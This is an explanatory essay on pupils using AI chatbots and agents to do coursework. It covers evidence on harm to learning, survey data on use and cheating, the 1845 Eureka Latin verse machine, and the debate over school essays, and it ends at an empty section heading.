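# Students using AI to write assignments: harm to learning and the responses of teachers and schools

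## What coursework is for and what could count as harm

Coursework is the work that a teacher sets during a course, from nightly exercises to long essays, whether or not it counts towards a grade. Pupils do much of it at home, where no teacher can watch. Since November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, they have been able to have an AI system do it for them. ChatGPT is built on a large language model, a program trained on enormous quantities of text to produce more text, and it writes essays and solves exercises on request. Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and the Chinese systems DeepSeek and Doubao do the same. Most teenagers in richer countries now use such a system for schoolwork at least sometimes. Teachers, examination boards and ministries disagree about how much this damages learning and what schools should do about it.

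### Practice and certification

Teachers set coursework so that pupils learn by doing it and so that there is finished work to mark. A sheet of twenty equations is mostly practice. A history project that makes up a fifth of the final grade is mostly certification, because universities, employers and next year's teacher will rely on the mark as evidence of what the pupil can do. Many tasks serve both purposes, such as an essay that teaches a pupil to argue and also counts towards a grade. An MIT committee that reviewed the use of AI in the university's teaching concluded that AI weakens problem sets, long essays and take-home exams both as ways to learn and as assessments (MIT, 2026).

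A teacher who sets twenty equations already has the answers. Pupils are meant to learn by spending half an hour solving them, and a pupil who pastes the sheet into a chatbot gets the answers without that practice. Only that pupil is harmed, because a classmate who does the sheet by hand still learns just as much.

AI use undermines certification more widely than it harms learning. A mark is useful only if the work shows what the pupil knows or can do, and once a marker cannot tell who wrote an essay, even an honest pupil's mark is less useful. A pupil who already knows the causes of the First World War, but has an AI system write them up because the deadline is an hour away, loses some writing practice and little history, yet the mark is no longer evidence of what the pupil can do. MIT's students told the committee that they were most tempted when a deadline was close. A remedy for one problem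 may therefore do nothing for the other. Supervised exams restore the value of the grade, but the MIT committee warned that giving them too much weight reduces students' incentive to work through the long, hard assignments from which they learn most.

As of late 2026, AI systems can do nearly all written schoolwork. The MIT committee judged that they can give reasonable responses to "almost any written assignment in our undergraduate curriculum", including proofs and programming, and school assignments are mostly easier than that. Common Sense Media, the American children's media charity that published *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), tested AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google's search page, and found that it completed every homework assignment the testers gave it.

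Students no longer even need to copy and paste, because AI systems called agents can operate a web browser by themselves. College teachers quoted in California Virtual Campus' *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) had seen agents use a student's password to log in to Canvas, a website where many schools and colleges set and collect work. The agents read the course material, completed quizzes and discussion posts, and appeared to the site as an ordinary browser. 404 Media's *What's the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework* covers one such product, Einstein, whose developers advertise that it will attend lectures, write papers and take tests for the student.

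### Harm as a comparison

Public debate about pupils' use of AI is mostly about cheating, which means breaking a rule and is different from harm to learning. An AI system harms a pupil's learning if the pupil ends up knowing less, or able to do less, than if they had done the task without it. This can happen even when the teacher allows AI, and it doesn't necessarily happen when a pupil uses AI against the rules. A school psychologist writing in Fortune (2026) similarly argued that schools need to ask whether there is evidence that pupils learned anything, as well as whether they cheated.

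The words "without it" make the definition hard to apply, because pupils differ in what they would have done without AI. Suppose three pupils each have a chatbot fill in the same chemistry worksheet. The first would otherwise have spent forty minutes on it and got most of it right, so he loses forty minutes of practice. The second would have copied it from a friend and loses almost nothing. The third would have handed in a blank sheet, and might even learn a little if he reads the chatbot's working. An average over a class mixes all three, so nobody can say how large the harm is without knowing how common each kind of pupil is.

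There is some evidence on the second pupil. Challenge Success, a nonprofit affiliated with Stanford's education school, surveyed American high-school students in three waves between early 2024 and autumn 2025, with between 6,499 and 22,460 respondents in each. *When AI Replaces the Friend Who “Helped” With Chemistry Homework* (2026) reports that working together on tasks meant to be done alone became less common, copying homework declined somewhat, and unauthorised use of AI rose slightly. This looks like substitution, though averages for whole samples cannot show that the same pupils switched. Challenge Success does not think the change is harmless, because a friend who explains the homework learns from putting it into words, and that benefit is lost when a chatbot explains it instead.

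### Assisted and unassisted performance

Lena, an invented fifteen-year-old pupil, does her own maths homework in the autumn term, averaging 68 per cent on it and scoring 66 per cent in the exam. In the spring she starts pasting the problems into a chatbot. Her homework average rises to 94 per cent, so a parent who saw only the homework would think she was doing much better, but her exam mark falls to 57 per cent. The 94 per cent is her assisted performance, meaning how well she does with the AI system at hand, and the 57 per cent is her unassisted performance, meaning how well she does later without it. Unassisted performance is the usual measure of learning.

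Lena's nine-point fall does not by itself prove harm, because the spring topics may have been harder. If classmates who never used a chatbot also dropped, say from 66 to 61, only four of her nine points remain unexplained. Economists call this method difference-in-differences: comparing the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. It cannot rule out that pupils who take up chatbots were already losing interest in maths. A randomised trial also addresses that problem, because chance decides who gets the tool.

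Researchers sometimes call a gap like Lena's a "learning penalty", a term that Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, use when students' work improves with AI but their later independent work gets worse. Their randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland suggests that a loss can have causes other than handing in AI-written text. Some course sections got an AI tutor meant to help them study. Among sections of the same course, those with the tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation is the typical distance of scores from their average), and their activity on the course website was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all courses, the drop in grades was 0.29 standard deviations and less statistically certain.

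Psychologists have spent decades studying practice testing, which is closely related to the question of why pupils should do the work themselves when they could read a chatbot's correct answer. In the standard experiment, two groups read the same passage, then one group rereads it while the other puts it away and tries to recall it. The rereaders often do as well or better on a test minutes later, but after a week the group that had to recall the passage usually remembers more. Recalling something strengthens the memory of it in a way that rereading does not. Producing an answer also shows pupils what they do not know. Reading a fluent solution hides these gaps, which is why the MIT committee warned that a right answer from a chatbot can create an illusion of learning.

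There is less direct evidence on how AI affects learning in schools than the public argument suggests. Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* cites a review of more than 800 studies of AI in schools, only 20 of which were high-quality studies of whether AI caused changes in learning. In those studies, pupils often did better work with AI, but the gain often disappeared or reversed when they worked without it.

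### Four kinds of harm and how to measure them

The most obvious harm is that pupils know less of the subject. Researchers measure this by giving a supervised test without AI some time after the homework, then comparing the scores of pupils who used AI for the homework with those of similar pupils who did not.

A second harm is to grades as evidence of what pupils know, and it shows up as a gap between their scores at home and their scores under supervision. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for both harms in the records of ALEKS, an American online maths platform. They compared word problems, which are plain text that a pupil can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with graph problems, which require the pupil to read a plot and drag parts of it around on the screen. If pupils were outsourcing their work, the time they spent on word problems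 should have fallen relative to graph problems after ChatGPT's release. Over eleven quarters, the relative fall reached 31 per cent among high-school pupils and 9 per cent among middle-school pupils, with no detectable change in Grade 5, where children are about ten.

Spending less time might only mean that pupils had become more efficient, so the researchers also examined a placement test that ALEKS runs for students entering college, who take it either at a supervised test centre or at home. On questions that the software assigned at random, the odds of getting a word problem right, relative to graph problems, fell by 25 per cent under supervision over the same eleven quarters but rose by 85 per cent at home. This is the same pattern as in Lena's case, but on a national scale. For a question that three in four students used to get right, these changes would mean about 69 per cent correct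 in the test centre and 85 per cent at home.

Of the two results, only the supervised one bears on learning, and it is the less certain. It rests on 6,698 answers, and the margin of error runs from a fall of 2 per cent to one of 44 per cent. Rismanchian and colleagues never observed anyone using AI, and their placement data and study-time data cover different students. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The team argues that no other cause they can identify predicts both a fall under supervision and a rise at home. But two causes together could produce that pattern. Students may use AI during the home test, which would explain the rise, while weaker reading makes them do worse on word problems in the test centre. According to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results*, average reading scores fell by 28 points across the organisation's mostly rich member countries between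 2015 and 2025. However, results on word and graph problems were moving in step in the supervised data before ChatGPT appeared, which weakens the reading explanation. The evidence that students know less is only suggestive, though there is strong evidence that home scores have lost their meaning.

Weaker writing and reasoning are harder to measure than missing knowledge. An essay has no answer key, so researchers need trained markers who do not know which pupils had help. These skills also develop over years, so an experiment lasting an afternoon may miss the damage. Data on opinions is more plentiful. In surveys by RAND, an American research institute, the share of high-school students who thought AI was harming critical thinking rose from 55 to 65 per cent during 2025. Heather Schwartz, who co-directs the survey panel, told Education Week (2026) that believing this "isn’t proof that it’s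 harming your critical thinking", but added that a handful of studies do show AI working as a crutch.

AI use can also damage fairness and relations between pupils and teachers, even if everybody learns what they should. A pupil who writes an honest, average essay may get a lower mark than a classmate who had AI write theirs. Teachers at MIT told the committee that policing AI use was spoiling their relationship with students, and students feared false accusations. *As students use AI to cheat, state guidelines offer teachers little help* (Altavena, 2026) describes an English teacher, Paige Wyatt, who bought detection software with her own money. Researchers can count accusations and check how many were wrong, but they have to ask people about trust. They can also ask whether pupils know the rules. In the Common Sense Media survey, 35 per cent of teenagers did not know or understand their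 school's rules on AI, and 28 per cent said the rules varied a lot from teacher to teacher.

Coursework was never perfectly fair. Denise Pope, a Stanford education scholar, said in an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Education that schools could never be sure which students had help from a parent or tutor, and that they did not call that help cheating.

### How many pupils use AI, and for what

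The research centre NORC interviewed 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17 for Common Sense Media in April and May 2026, and 70 per cent said they used AI for schoolwork. Other American figures range from about half to more than four fifths, largely because the surveys ask different people different things:

- Schwartz and Diliberti (2026), in *More Students Use AI for Homework*, present the RAND data, which cover middle school through college. As eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* (2026) reported, the share using AI for homework went from 48 to 62 per cent between May and December 2025.
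- The Pew Research Center, whose survey of 1,458 teenagers Small (2026), in *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now ‘Normal’*, summarised, found 54 per cent using chatbots for schoolwork. One in ten used them for most or all of it.
- Stanford SCALE gives a figure of up to 84 per cent of high-school students by mid-2025.

The broadest source outside the United States is PISA, the OECD's international test of fifteen-year-olds, which first asked about AI in 2025. Just 14 per cent of students said they never or almost never used it for schoolwork, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). But only about one in five across member countries reported using AI almost daily, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*.

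"Using AI" covers everything from checking a finished answer to submitting an unedited AI-written essay, and the Common Sense Media survey is the most helpful source for distinguishing these uses. Among teenagers who used AI for schoolwork, 77 per cent used it to get first ideas, check finished work or get feedback on their own attempt, and 63 per cent used it to get answers. While 35 per cent corrected or improved the answer using what they knew, 31 per cent reworded it to sound like themselves and 25 per cent used it unchanged. Respondents could choose more than one option, so these groups overlap. Since 70 per cent of American teenagers had used AI for schoolwork, between a sixth and a fifth of all American teenagers have used an AI answer unchanged at least once. The survey did not ask how often, so a teenager who did it once is counted the same as one who does it every night.

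Judging by the PISA results, how pupils use AI may matter. Pupils who used AI for particular tasks, such as drafting or summarising a text, scored lower in science than those who did not. Pupils who used it weekly to help them learn scored about the same as non-users. These are correlations, and pupils who struggle with science may use AI more often.

### What pupils say about cheating

Although many pupils take answers from AI, their own reports do not show a sharp rise in cheating. *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses anonymous surveys that asked about cheating at three American high schools both before and after ChatGPT came out, an unusually good basis for comparison. The overall level stayed roughly the same, though some kinds of cheating rose and others fell. Most students thought it wrong to have a chatbot write a whole paper, but many thought it fine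 to have one explain a concept or help them get started. *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,354 students at six schools, taken a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, and again concludes that the pattern of cheating had not changed.

The panic may have been overdone. Cheating was already common before 2022, and a pupil who used to copy from a friend and now copies from a chatbot does not add to the total. But the two surveys covered few schools, at a time when fewer pupils used AI and the systems were much weaker.

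Self-reports also have problems that anonymity does not fix. People under-report what they are ashamed of, and a pupil who believes that rewording a chatbot's paragraph is allowed will not report it as cheating. Rismanchian and colleagues cite an earlier study of how 70 undergraduates produced their written work, in which more than half of those who showed clear signs of AI use denied it. Asking about other people gives very different results. In the Pew survey, nearly 60 per cent of teenagers said that students at their school used chatbots to cheat very or somewhat often. That figure is probably too high, because a whole year group can know about the same cheat. Records of what pupils did are a better guide than either kind of report, and both the American maths data and the homework and exam records of 26,811 pupils in China are hard to reconcile with the reassuring surveys.

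## A machine that composed Latin verse, London 1845

Machines could produce a kind of schoolwork long before 2022. In 1845 John Clark, a sixty-year-old printer from Bridgwater in the west of England, showed Londoners a wooden cabinet that composed lines of Latin verse. He called it the Eureka, and visitors paid a shilling to watch it at the Egyptian Hall, an exhibition building in Piccadilly. England's most expensive schools were making boys compose Latin verse, and some people noticed the connection at once, mostly as a joke. Teachers and reformers were also seriously debating whether boys should go on writing verses, but the machine had less to do with that debate than the timing suggests.

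### Peter's tables

A mathematician named John Peter published a mechanical procedure for making verses before Clark, in a 1677 booklet called *Artificial Versifying*. According to its cover, anyone who knew the alphabet and could count to nine could make hundreds of Latin hexameters without understanding a word of Latin. A hexameter is a line of six feet, which are units built from long and short syllables where English verse uses stressed and unstressed ones. Each of the first four feet is either a dactyl (one long syllable and two short) or a spondee (two long), the fifth is usually a dactyl, and the sixth has two syllables.

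Sharples (2023), in *John Clark's Latin Verse Machine*, explains how the method worked. Peter printed six tables of letters, one for each word of the line, and hid nine words in each table. The reader picks any six digits from 1 to 9, and each digit gives a starting square in one table. From there the reader copies out every ninth letter until a black square marks the end of the word. This works because Peter interleaved the nine words, putting the first letters in the first nine squares, the second letters in the next nine, and so on. He could have just listed the words, but Sharples remarks that this would have ruined the mystery. One possible line is *Perfida dicta mihi confirmant somnia multa*, roughly "false words confirm many dreams to me". Nine choices in each of six tables make 531,441 different lines.

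### How the Eureka made a line

Clark kept Peter's word order, metre and some of his gloomy vocabulary, but replaced the tables with clockwork. Six wooden drums lie in a row inside the cabinet, one for each word in a line of verse. Stiff wires of different lengths stick out of each drum, and each row of wires spells a word. Above the drums hang 47 wooden staves, each with the alphabet written down its front.

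When the operator moved a lever, the staves sank slowly until each rested on the tip of a wire. A long wire stopped its stave early, at a letter near the start of the alphabet, which showed in a small window at the front of the cabinet. A short wire let the stave fall further, to a letter such as V or X. To spell *densa* ("thick"), Clark needed long wires for D, E and A, a shorter one for N and a still shorter one for S. Spectators saw the letters change in the windows until a bell rang and they could read the whole line. The staves then rose again, a weight-driven catch set each drum spinning, and a sprung roller stopped it at a new row of wires. Friction and temperature affected how far each drum spun, so nobody could predict the next line. Each line took about a minute, while a music cylinder played the National Anthem, and after five lines the operator had to rewind the machine.

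The drums always produced an adjective, a noun, an adverb, a verb, a noun and an adjective, in that order. Clark used neuter plurals for the nouns and adjectives, and in Latin a neuter plural has the same form whether it is the subject or the object of the verb. Any noun on the second drum could therefore go with any verb on the fourth. He also filled each drum with words of the same rhythm, so swapping one for another did not change the metre. The table gives Sharples's count of the different words on each drum, with one word from each.

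| Drum | Kind of word | Different words | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | adjective | 15 | *horrida* | dreadful |
| 2 | noun | 16 | *castra* | camps |
| 3 | adverb | 16 | *palam* | openly |
| 4 | verb | 18 | *producunt* | bring forth |
| 5 | noun | 19 | *somnia* | dreams |
| 6 | adjective | 20 | *dira* | ill-omened |

Together the examples make *Horrida castra palam producunt somnia dira*, "dreadful camps openly bring forth ill-omened dreams". If the fifth drum stops at *vulnera* instead, the dreams become wounds and the line still scans. The third drum has seventeen rows of wires, but *foris* ("abroad") appears on it twice, which leaves sixteen different words. The machine can therefore make 15 × 16 × 16 × 18 × 19 × 20 = 26,265,600 lines from a vocabulary of 104 words, about fifty times as many lines as Peter's. The handbills advertised the show from noon to five and from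 seven to nine. At a line a minute during those hours, without pausing to wind the machine, Clark would have needed about 170 years to show every line.

Many of the lines were poor. Blandford (1963) wrote in *The Eureka* that, with rare exceptions, each line scans and makes sense, but according to Sharples he also found that three of the words, *puto*, *cito* and *mala*, have syllables of the wrong length for their places. If every row of wires is equally likely to come up, about one line in six contains at least one of these words. One line Sharples quotes, *Impia verba domi conjungunt crimina mala* ("wicked words at home connect evil crimes"), ends with *mala*.

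The machine's verse was also less varied than it looked. The rules of hexameter allow either of two feet in each of the first four places, which gives sixteen rhythms even if the fifth foot never varies. Poetry by Numbers' *Hexameters*, part of a University of Exeter project on the machine, points out that the Eureka used only one fixed pattern, while any schoolboy could vary his. Clark wrote that the rules of verse hamper a human versifier but help a mechanical one.

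### What people said about the machine

The satirical magazine Punch described an imaginary trial of the "Latin verse-grinder" before a committee of boys from English public schools (expensive private schools), who wanted their Latin exercises done with as little trouble as possible. In the story, the boys were so pleased that Eton, Harrow and Rugby ordered several double-barrelled Eurekas. This is the only reaction from 1845 in which pupils use the machine to get out of their work.

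William Ballantyne Hodgson, a Scottish educational reformer, met Clark at the Egyptian Hall. In a letter that Sharples quotes, he complained that the verses made little sense and had recurring errors in quantity (syllable length). He also suspected that the machine's range was much smaller than Clark said, which was true of the variety of its lines but not of their number. In a joke aimed at schools as much as at Clark, he added that Clark had spent fifteen years on the machine, when a school could turn a boy into "a verse-making machine" in ten.

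P. A. Nuttall made the most exact criticism in a letter to The Athenaeum, a literary weekly. He called the Eureka little better than a puzzle and explained how a schoolboy could get the same result with paper. The boy would write suitable words on slips, sort the slips into six piles by grammar and rhythm, and draw one from each pile. Clark replied in the same magazine that Nuttall had missed the principle. The machine, he said, composed from separate letters, not ready-made words, and illustrated a general law he called "kaleidoscopic evolution", by which regular patterns emerge from chance arrangements.

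Nuttall was right about the output, because the letters could only spell the words that Clark had fixed on the drums. Six piles of slips with the same words would give the same lines. Sharples is more sympathetic and points out that Clark could have changed the vocabulary by fitting wires of other lengths. That makes the Eureka more adaptable than a machine with words painted on its drums, but somebody still has to choose the words. Clark was making a claim about invention and the mind. In his pamphlet he wrote of each line being conceived "in the mind of the machine", though he denied that it had any will or consciousness. When asked what use it was, he compared it to an acorn, which is not much use until it grows, but nothing in this suggests that he meant it for schoolboys.

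Sources disagree about several of the dates. Sharples says Clark finished in 1845 but gives the year he started as 1832 in one place and 1830 in another. WBS's *Latin Verse Machine (The Eureka)*, an online reference entry, gives 1830 to 1843. Hodgson's fifteen years would fit 1830 to 1845, and Clark certainly had a design by 1837, when he first printed the pamphlet. The handbills date from April 1845, but Atlas Obscura's *The Eureka Machine* (2016) says the crowds arrived in July. Nuttall's letter is dated 28 June, so people were evidently discussing the machine before July. Sharples dates Clark's reply to 2 July in one place and 5 July in another. The later date is probably that of the printed issue, because it falls a week after Nuttall's letter.

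### Verses as homework

The jokes worked because readers knew Latin verse as a school exercise. Keeline estimates in *Are You Smarter than a Sixth-Former* that a boy on the classical track might have written more than 10,000 lines of it between the ages of eight and eighteen, more than there are in Virgil's *Aeneid*. Sydney Smith, the clergyman and wit, said he had written about as many lines at school and that no sane man would dream of writing another in later life.

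Much of this was assembly work, especially for younger boys. Beginners' manuals printed passages of English already rearranged into Latin word order. The boy looked up each word and reordered the results until they fitted the metre. The headmaster of the City of London School, lecturing to teachers in 1882, described how a boy might waste twenty minutes trying to fit *bellum*, the usual word for war, into a line where only the archaic form *duellum* would fit. These boys were choosing words for their syllables and fitting them into a pattern, as Clark's drums did. Poetry by Numbers' *History* suggests that Clark may have known of such complaints about mechanical teaching when he chose hexameters, but it offers no direct evidence.

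Boys had better ways than a machine to avoid writing verses. When Richard Jebb, later a celebrated Greek scholar, was a pupil at Charterhouse, other boys used to queue outside his study to have him write theirs. Keeline quotes a comment from a history of the school that this was perhaps good for Jebb, if for no one else, and that it at least gave the school's Latin verse a consistent style.

### The argument over classical education

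Sharples connects the exhibition with a "hexameter mania", which he describes as a debate about classics in schools. Poetry by Numbers, however, presents the loudest dispute of the 1840s as literary. Critics were arguing about whether poets should write hexameters in English, as Lancelot Shadwell did in his 1844 translation of the *Iliad* and Longfellow did in *Evangeline* in 1847. People were already arguing about what boys should learn, but the main texts on that question date from the 1860s, long after the Eureka had left London.

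Defenders of verse composition thought it trained more than a knack. Thomas Balston of Eton told a pupil in about 1843 that a boy who could not write good verses could never be a man of taste, and that without taste he could hardly hope to be of use in the world. Original Latin verse was described in the preface to an American textbook of 1845 as the truest and most enduring ornament of a classical education. Stephen Hawtrey, another Eton master, argued in 1868 that writing verse strengthened the mind. He feared that boys who learned about the electric telegraph and chloroform instead would grow up "less vigorous-minded". A former Rugby master told teachers in 1882 that composition also gave boys command of the language, and his reasoning applies to most homework. He said that in an oral lesson a boy can say he could not make the passage out, but in a written composition he has to solve his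 own difficulties before the master steps in. He thought it useless simply to hand out model versions, because most boys never understood why these were better than their own. He also said that a boy who was not idle and still hated his verses was wasting his time and should do something else.

The textbook preface is known through a review by the American critic Margaret Fuller in the New-York Daily Tribune of 12 May 1845. Fuller doubted whether there was time for writing verse in dead languages when science and modern literature had so much to offer, and she thought that no amount of verse written by rule would make anyone a poet. But she granted that the exercise could refine taste and train the ear. She said it would be truly valuable if teachers conveyed the spirit of the ancient poets along with their metres, but complained that they seldom did.

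Frederic Farrar, a master at Harrow, went much further in an 1867 essay against verse composition as a general part of education (Rapple, 1995, *Dean Frederic Farrar (1831-1903)*). Farrar, an accomplished classicist, argued that the long hours spent on composition would be better spent on history, modern languages, English literature and above all science. In a lecture the same year, he said that only about a quarter of public-school boys went on to university, though the schools designed their teaching for university entrance. He said that many even of that quarter left school knowing little Latin or Greek and almost nothing else.

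John Conington, the professor of Latin at Oxford, agreed that verse was not for every boy but accused Farrar of exaggerating wildly. Hawtrey asked how much of Farrar's skill in attacking verse composition came from his own training in it. That is a good debating point, but it does not support teaching verse to boys who would never be good at it. The Spectator's *Essays on a Liberal Education*, a January 1868 review of the volume containing Farrar's essay, took a middle position. It would have dropped Greek verse altogether and kept Latin verse only in the highest forms. The reviewer, who had taught, was reluctant to lose verse entirely because it was the only schoolwork pupils admitted to liking.

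### What the boys could do

Both sides relied mostly on their own experience. Keeline found better evidence in the archives of King's College, Cambridge, which had kept candidates' answers in Latin and Greek composition from its 1882 and 1883 entrance examinations. Historians such as Mary Beard and Françoise Waquet had argued that most pupils of the past never became very good at the ancient languages, but had few actual answers as evidence.

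One of the candidates in 1883 was John Withers, a nineteen-year-old rower who later became a solicitor and a member of parliament. He had to translate into Latin verse the passage of Milton's *Paradise Lost* in which Satan leaps the wall of Eden and perches on the Tree of Life like a cormorant. He wrote fifteen hexameters using only pen and paper. The examiners marked a wrong vowel length and a noun with the wrong gender, and they rejected the words for crane and raven that he tried for "cormorant". The most common translation among the candidates was *mergus*, a diving bird, which Keeline considers an excellent choice. Every candidate whose script survives finished the paper. In 1882, M. R. James, who became a scholar and a writer of ghost stories, had produced eighteen hexameters and a page of Latin prose in three hours.

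These results are evidence that some boys learned something, but they do not refute Farrar. Candidates for King's were among the minority of boys who persisted and hoped for a place at Cambridge, and many came from Eton, the school best known for this kind of work. Most of the boys Farrar had in mind never sat such an examination. The scripts also do not show that writing verse made these candidates good at Latin. Keeline estimates that they had spent about forty hours a week on Latin and Greek for six years, mostly reading, memorising and translating. He thinks that one could hardly design a worse system, and that it worked only because boys spent so many hours on it. The pupils of W. H. D. Rouse, a headmaster of the early twentieth century, learned by hearing Latin and Greek spoken every day, and they did just as well as public-school boys in verse examinations.

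### The slow end of compulsory verse

Schools first made Latin verse optional for boys who were bad at it, then gradually gave it less time. No government or examining body abolished it in a single decision. In 1861 the government appointed the Clarendon Commission to investigate nine leading schools. One timetable in its 1864 report gave classics 19 of the 22 weekly lesson hours. The commission recommended giving classics about three-fifths of lesson time, and the schools resisted. But after 1868 a new headmaster at Eton, John Hornby, made room for subjects such as French and German and let pupils with no aptitude for verse write more prose instead. According to The Spectator, Harrow had by then adopted part of Farrar's proposal.

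Even so, schools kept setting the exercise. In his 1882 lecture the City of London headmaster called it "tedious, mechanical, and profitless" as schools then taught it, and doubted that it would survive another generation. He proposed that boys start it at thirteen or fourteen and that the weaker ones be allowed to stop after a year. Keeline reproduces a November 1954 entrance paper for the public schools in which candidates still had to put translated verses by Ovid back into Latin, though by then the examiners supplied some of the vocabulary.

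Sharples believes that the Eureka strengthened the case against these exercises. The contemporary evidence for that is mainly jokes, and nothing suggests that the machine affected what any school taught. Hornby's changes came more than twenty years after the exhibition, and by 1850 a writer in *Chambers's Edinburgh Journal* was already confusing the Eureka with a talking machine. The commission and Farrar wanted time for other subjects, and would have wanted it even if Clark had never exhibited his machine. Peter's tables are stronger evidence against Sharples's view, because they had let anyone produce hexameters without knowing Latin from 1677, and schools went on setting Latin verse for more than two centuries afterwards.

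### How far the parallel goes

The Eureka could not have done anybody's homework, because masters set a theme or a passage to translate and nobody could tell the machine what to write about. A boy who wanted verses on a set theme had to find someone like Jebb. Each of the machine's lines stood alone, so twenty of them did not make a poem. Eton was best known for elegiacs, which alternate hexameters with a shorter line that the Eureka could not make. Poetry by Numbers' *Automata* takes Punch's joke too seriously when it suggests that the machine might have relieved boys of their verse homework.

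Unlike the Eureka, AI systems write on the theme the teacher has set. When Sharples asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model much less capable than today's systems, for original Latin verse, it produced grammatical Latin that did not scan. The Eureka's lines usually scanned but often made little sense.

The Victorian case is relevant to the claim, now made by some critics of homework, that a task a machine can do is not worth setting. A boy who drew slips from Nuttall's six piles would have produced a correct hexameter without learning any Latin. If composing verse taught Latin, it did so through the choices that the slips made unnecessary, and a boy who still made those choices learned as much as he would have without the machine. Farrar's objection did not depend on machines. He thought the hours would be better spent on science, and whether he was right depends on what each subject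 teaches.

However, a machine can show how little an exercise requires. If a device that doesn't understand Latin can produce work that satisfies the person marking it, then a good mark is no evidence that the pupil understands Latin. Hodgson's remark about turning a boy into a verse-making machine hints at this. The Eureka could not be used to prove it, because no Eton master would have accepted its unconnected lines for the exercise he had set, whereas AI-written essays often do satisfy the teachers who mark them.

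## The argument over the school essay since 2022

Six months before ChatGPT appeared, Mike Sharples, a professor at the Open University, warned teachers that a machine could write their pupils' essays. In *Automated Essay Writing* (2022), he described giving GPT-3 the first few words of an essay on learning styles. The program finished the essay in seconds, but it invented a study and cited an article that does not exist. Two plagiarism checkers rated the text more than 95 per cent original, because GPT-3 generates sentences rather than copying them. Sharples wrote that such systems "democratise cheating". Companies that sell essays to students charged up to £400 for twenty pages, while GPT-3 cost about 50 US cents an essay.

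Few people outside universities noticed until December 2022, when The Atlantic ran two essays within three days. In one of them, *The College Essay Is Dead*, the writer and former Shakespeare professor Stephen Marche (2022) quoted the opening of Sharples's machine-written essay and said he would probably give it a B+. He predicted that academia would need ten years to face the change, including five for students to learn the technology and professors to notice. Schools noticed within weeks, and by 4 January 2023 the academic dean Bruder (2023), in *What ChatGPT Means for How We Teach Writing*, reported many worries from teachers in every subject.

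The other Atlantic essay, *Chatbot GPT and The End of High School English* (Herman, 2022), was by Daniel Herman, an English teacher at a private school in Berkeley, California. He thought ChatGPT already wrote better than most of the students a typical teacher sees. Colleagues were planning to have essays written by hand or in class, but he thought they should first ask whether essays were still worth setting. A few months later he had decided they were not. According to *Let AI do it* (Jacobs, 2023), one of Herman's pupils had spent weeks on a paper about whaling and global capitalism, then watched ChatGPT produce a similar one in seconds the day before it was due. Herman said "good riddance" to essay teaching and moved his courses towards reading.

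Teachers, pupils, novelists and officials have been arguing about this ever since, mostly with the same six arguments. It helps to try them on a single piece of work. Suppose Lena, the fifteen-year-old with the maths homework, has to write 800 words at home on why Ralph loses control of the other boys in *Lord of the Flies*. She could use a chatbot in three ways:

- **Ideas only.** She asks for possible reasons, picks the boys' fear of the beast from a list of five, closes the chatbot, finds the passages and writes the essay herself.
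- **Rewriting.** She works out her own answer and writes a clumsy full draft, then has the chatbot rewrite it and hands in the new version.
- **Whole text.** She pastes in the question and hands in whatever comes back, without having finished the novel.

### The forklift in the weight room

The best-known image in the debate comes from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who likens having ChatGPT write an essay to bringing a forklift into a weight room. His *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024) credits the linguist Emily Bender with the observation that teachers do not set essays because the world needs more of them. Teachers set them to exercise students' thinking, and a student who has ChatGPT write the essay misses that exercise. In a talk quoted in *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, Chiang compared students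 to athletes who do not yet know which sport they will play, but whose teachers know that strength training will help.

John Warner, who taught college writing for many years, says he only fully understands what he thinks by writing it down, which is a reason to think students benefit from the writing itself. In his book *More Than Words* (2025), he therefore rejects even the popular compromise in which AI produces a first draft and the student improves it. *How can I know what I think*, Hillman's review of the book, quotes his view that the first draft matters most because it "establishes the intention behind the expression". Steve Graham, an educational psychologist at Arizona State University, goes further. He told the New York Times, in an article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *What do students lose when they stop writing?* (2026), that pupils cannot hand over any stage of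 writing, from brainstorming to final polish, without losing something.

The best reply is that some of the effort may not build any skill worth having. Nick Hillman, who runs a British think tank on higher education, recalls that the best young historian he ever taught had terrible handwriting. He suggests that AI might be most useful at the end of the writing process, as an editor. Warner's own point about first drafts gives this some support, because if students work out what they mean in the first draft, they lose less by having AI edit it afterward.

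Chiang's claim that essays prepare students for any job is also open to doubt. Psychologists have tested a more literal kind of brain training, in which people practise holding things in working memory. *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018), a review of research for an English education charity, cites an analysis in which such training raised mathematical ability by less than 0.1 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero. Essay writing involves much more than a memory drill, so this result is only a reason not to assume that any kind of mental effort makes people better at everything. Writing essays very probably makes pupils better at writing essays and at the subject they write about.

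Nobody in the debate claims that Lena learns much from the essay the chatbot wrote in full. The other two are harder to rank. The essay the chatbot rewrote will look more machine-made to her teacher, but she found the argument and struggled through a draft herself. She wrote every sentence of the ideas-only essay, but because a chatbot supplied the ideas, she didn't have to ask herself what the novel is about. On Warner's view, she may well have learned more from the rewritten essay.

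This argument concerns work set as practice, and it would be seriously weakened if pupils who had let AI write their essays for a year could then write unaided as well as classmates who had written their own. A pupil's use of AI can also harm classmates. In *I'm a High Schooler. AI Is Demolishing My Education*, Ashanty Rosario (2025), then in her last year at a public school in New York, describes a lesson on the memoir of Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery. A classmate pasted the chapter into ChatGPT and got back the notes that pupils were supposed to bring to the discussion. Rosario thought this flattened the discussion for everybody. She had also loved her school's debate team, but says it felt empty once competitors were using chatbots to build their arguments between rounds.

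### Tasks that a machine can do

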